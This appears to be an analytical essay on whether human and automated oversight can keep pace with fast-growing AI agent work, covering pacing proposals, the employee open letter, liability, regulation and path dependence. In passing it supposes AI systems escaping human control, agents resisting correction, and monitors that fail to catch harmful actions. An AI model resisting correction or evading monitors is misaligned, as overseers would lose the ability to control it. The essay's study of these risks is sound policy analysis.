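Suppose that people and automated tools can together check four times as much agent work as needs checking today. The need doubles every 3.6 months, like METR's latest estimate for time horizons, and the capacity doubles every seven. After t months the need is 2^(t/3.6) times what it was, and the capacity is 4 × 2^(t/7) times today's need. They are equal when

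t/3.6 = 2 + t/7

The 2 is there because a fourfold margin is two doublings. Solving for t gives about 15 months.

| Starting margin | Need doubles every | Capacity doubles every | Months until they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.6 months | 7 months | 15 |
| 4 times | 3.6 months | Stays fixed | 7 |
| 4 times | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | Never |
| 8 times | 3.6 months | 7 months | 22 |
| 4 times | 5 months | 7 months | 35 |

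This is an illustration, not a forecast. The fourfold margin and the seven months are invented, and nobody knows how an agent's time horizon, which measures how hard a task it can complete, relates to the need for oversight. An agent that can handle tasks ten times as long might need less checking because it makes fewer mistakes, or more because people trust it with much riskier work.

The table shows how much depends on the growth rates. Doubling the starting margin, which might mean hiring twice as many reviewers and buying twice as many tools, gains about seven months. Slowing the growth of the need so that it doubles every five months instead of every 3.6 gains 20 months.

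There is no abrupt change at the meeting point either. Capacity would still cover 91% of the need a month later, and about a third a year later. An organisation in that position would check samples and would probably describe this as a sensible risk-based approach.

The need for correction may be growing faster. Mowshowitz reads METR's November assessment as finding no bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

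The capacity to check AI agents isn't fixed, because the same models can do some of the checking. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its models did much of the finding. If checking tools improve as fast as the agents they check, the need for checking won't outgrow that capacity. Using models as checkers works better for security bugs, which somebody can confirm, than for questions of judgement, where the models are weaker.

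### Whether institutions can act in time

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz stresses that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

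The signatories' main concern about the window was that nobody has the authority to pause training at every company. A company can pause its own training, as OpenAI did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem, which is also the problem in the two-firm game.

The signatures are some evidence that people close to the technology are worried. But by one rough count, the signatories made up only about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nearly half worked at Anthropic. Many were senior, including Amodei and Pachocki. The letter was deliberately mild so that people with different views could sign it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that it understated the danger. He doubts that security measures would help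 once AI systems start improving themselves in earnest, so for him the window that matters closes when systems can resist correction.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He argued that the ability to govern the technology must evolve "just as quickly as the technology itself", according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

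A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, so even a framework that arrived on time would face a much larger problem than the one it was designed to solve. Frameworks also take time to come into force after they are agreed. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the main oversight duties still haven't begun. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) accepts that AI will probably advance faster than governments can act, so it calls on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves that outsiders could verify.

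Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect market forces to keep people in control, think institutions have far more time than this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, and argue that the spread is slow because people, organisations and institutions change slowly. Their example is electricity. Factories gained little from it for decades, until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. That would give regulators, insurers and professions time to learn from early failures.

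The electricity example fits path dependence well. A factory owner who had only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor could easily have gone back, but one who had rebuilt the factory could not. If firms take ten years to reorganise around agents, the cost of restoring human roles should also rise slowly. Anthropic's business customers who don't use Claude for coding spend little on average, which is consistent with a slow rise.

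The argument is weaker for software that people already use. Auto mode became Claude Code's default within months of its preview, without users having to do anything. Once a firm has given an agent access to its systems, a stronger model or a looser setting can take effect overnight. Slow adoption would also slow the spread of better oversight, since hospitals and banks that take ten years to reorganise around agents may take just as long to learn how to supervise them.

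### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's September essay explains why he now supports slowing down, though he thought it made little sense in 2023. Back then, he questioned what anyone would do with the extra time, because models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone effectively, and researchers couldn't have learned much about those dangers from them. Researchers can learn more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment would greatly reduce the risk.

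The model of checking capacity supports his reasoning. If the need for checking stops growing for six weeks while capacity keeps growing, the need catches up with capacity about 12 weeks later than it would have without the pause. If capacity is fixed, the delay is only six weeks. A pause therefore delays that point by more than its own length when people use it to get better at checking.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and thresholds that hold back models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He rejects a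 general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, during which safety and security teams can use a new model. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

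The length of the wait could matter a great deal. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months and the need for checking stops growing during each wait. A 14-day wait would then lengthen the need's doubling time from 3.6 months to about 4.2, and the need would reach capacity after 20 months instead of 15. A 60-day wait would lengthen the doubling time to about six months, and the need would reach capacity after almost seven years. With a 90-day wait, the need would grow slightly more slowly than capacity and never reach it.

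The true effects would be much smaller, because researchers and older models keep working during the wait and the deployment overhang lets customers give existing agents more to do. Even so, the calculation suggests that a 14-day wait achieves little, and that a longer one might achieve a lot if it slowed progress.

The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If AI is six generations away from escaping human control, an estimate he considers optimistic, a 14-day wait for each generation delays the escape by 84 days. He thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. Amodei's position is that Anthropic will take small steps alone and larger ones only if the law binds everyone. A firm in the two-firm game behaves the same way when it wants the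 charge but doesn't want to be the only one paying it.

Other critics object to who is making the proposal. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, by contrast, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous and wants regulation, but he doesn't think the industry should police itself, least of all under a plan from the company that was winning.

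The accusation of regulatory capture is reasonable to raise but hard to settle. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they wouldn't burden small firms, but a challenger would become subject to them just as it caught up. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company looking for protection would usually ask for the opposite. A rule can also benefit the companies that propose it and still be a good rule. Both firms in the two-firm game earned more with the charge than without it.

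*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Liability has an advantage, because it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what safe development looks like. But it only works after harm has happened, and only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to a company and finds that the company can pay. If the window for correction closes because nobody notices mistakes, liability will often come too late. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

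### Rules that arrive too early

Acting early is also risky, because the Collingridge dilemma applies to regulators too. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that even developers are very uncertain about AI's future risks. One participant in its discussions complained that at least five years of talks had not produced agreement on the right model of governance. Legislators who act before there is agreement may choose badly and then find the choice hard to undo.

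Amodei's waiting period shows how this could happen. It assumes that the danger comes from strong new models that help build stronger ones. If most of the harm came instead from ordinary firms handing more work to existing agents, the rule would slow the wrong thing, while companies and officials built their schedules and careers around it. His proposal would also let the agency lengthen the wait, but doesn't mention shortening it.

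However, the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties is some evidence that legislators can revise early rules, though in this case they delayed the duties without improving them.

Preparing to slow AI development without committing to do so is a partial answer. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the ability to slow down without specifying a speed, and one signatory, an OpenAI employee, promised to oppose a "bureaucratic hell" of impossible requirements. Tools for verifying what a company is training would be useful under many different rules, so building them is close to Collingridge's advice to choose options that are easy to abandon. But governments might build the tools and then fail to agree on when to use them.

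### Whether a closed window can reopen

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the strongest version of the view that some opportunities for correction close permanently. It concerns effects that could easily have gone another way, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and predictably change how good that future is. MacAskill argues that an unpredictable process can still end in a lasting state, as a roulette ball settles in one slot, in response to the common objection that nothing lasts because history has always been in flux.

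His reasons for expecting history to settle involve AI far more capable than today's agents. Rulers have lost control in the past because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values or faced disruptions they hadn't foreseen. A government with advanced AI might avoid all of these. It could train an AI to enforce its constitution, store copies in several places, and use the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted.

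MacAskill also argues that the point of no return could come well before such technology exists, through what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who can secure power for ten years may use that time to secure another 20, and then 40 more. Something similar could happen on a small scale with agents. A firm with a two-year contract that requires weekly releases could lose its last reviewers during those two years, and then have to sign another contract when the first one ends. But while MacAskill's leaders are trying to stay in power, no one at the payroll firm is trying to keep review from coming back, although its vendor might prefer that it didn't.

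He doesn't claim any of this is certain. He expects the uncertainty about how good the future will be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. His essay supports the idea that temporary advantages can become permanent, but offers no evidence that current deployments of agents are making such advantages permanent.

An accident can reopen the window for correction at an ordinary firm. Suppose that after a bad failure the payroll firm realises that review would prevent 5 million a year in harm, rather than 3 million. Restoring review is now worth (5 − 1) × 2 = 8 million, which is more than the 6 million it costs. A better review tool could also make restoration worthwhile, without an accident, by cutting its cost to below 4 million.

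How much an accident helps depends on what closed the window:

- If people had stopped paying attention, they will start again almost at once.
- If reversal was too expensive, they may now think it worth the money, though training new reviewers still takes years.
- If nobody had authority, legislators may grant it, probably after months or years of argument.
- If agents are resisting control, an accident makes the need for control more obvious without providing any.

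Relying on accidents also assumes that one will be bad enough to change people's minds, visible enough to be traced to the agent, and small enough to recover from. The Hugging Face incident came close to meeting these conditions. It did little economic damage, yet it led OpenAI to pause some training and helped convince Amodei that the industry should slow down. OpenAI's main training run restarted within weeks, so an accident may reopen the window for correction only briefly.

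### One window or many

The time firms have to restore human oversight will vary widely. A software company that has dismissed its reviewers may already be past the point where bringing them back is worth the expense, while a hospital that has never let an agent act alone has lost no oversight yet. Sectors will differ for the same reasons, with software reaching that point early and medicine and banking probably much later. If so, the firms that reach it first can serve as a warning to the rest.

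Firms' windows for correction are linked, though, because most agents run on models from three developers. One change to a default setting, or one model whose reasoning nobody can read, affects thousands of firms on the same day. For the developers' own research, there is closer to a single window that all firms share. If people lose track of how the leading companies build their models, careful oversight by a hospital that uses those models can't make up for it.

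This explains part of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss the separate windows for correction at firms that use AI, and the slow pace of organisational change is good evidence that most of those are still open. The signatories of the letter and Amodei mostly discuss the shared window at the frontier, where AI adoption has been fast. Both sides could be right about their own subject, but they still disagree about how much developments at the frontier can harm everyone else before ordinary institutions can react.

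### What would count against each side

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz traces many disputes about pacing to different expectations of how fast AI will progress. If he is right, several of these disputes should be testable within a few years.

| View | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The window is closing | Agents do ten times as much work, yet the number of harmful actions that get past the checks doesn't rise; firms that ran agents unreviewed for two years restore review within weeks |
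| Adoption is slow enough for institutions to adapt | Hospitals, banks and government offices dismantle human review within two or three years |
| Liability is enough | Agents cause serious harm that nobody can trace, or that exceeds what the responsible company can pay |
| Pacing rules are regulatory capture | New companies keep reaching the frontier under the rules, and the established ones lose money by complying |
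| Early rules fix the wrong design | Legislators revise them promptly when the evidence changes, and firms adjust without much expense |
| An accident will reopen the window | Serious failures bring a few weeks of caution, after which firms return to the same level of autonomy |

If people detect fewer harmful actions, agents may be behaving better or the monitors may be failing. Planting errors to see whether the monitors catch them would help to tell which. The test of adoption will give a clear result, but it may come too late, because nobody can show that hospitals dismantled human review within three years until they have done so.
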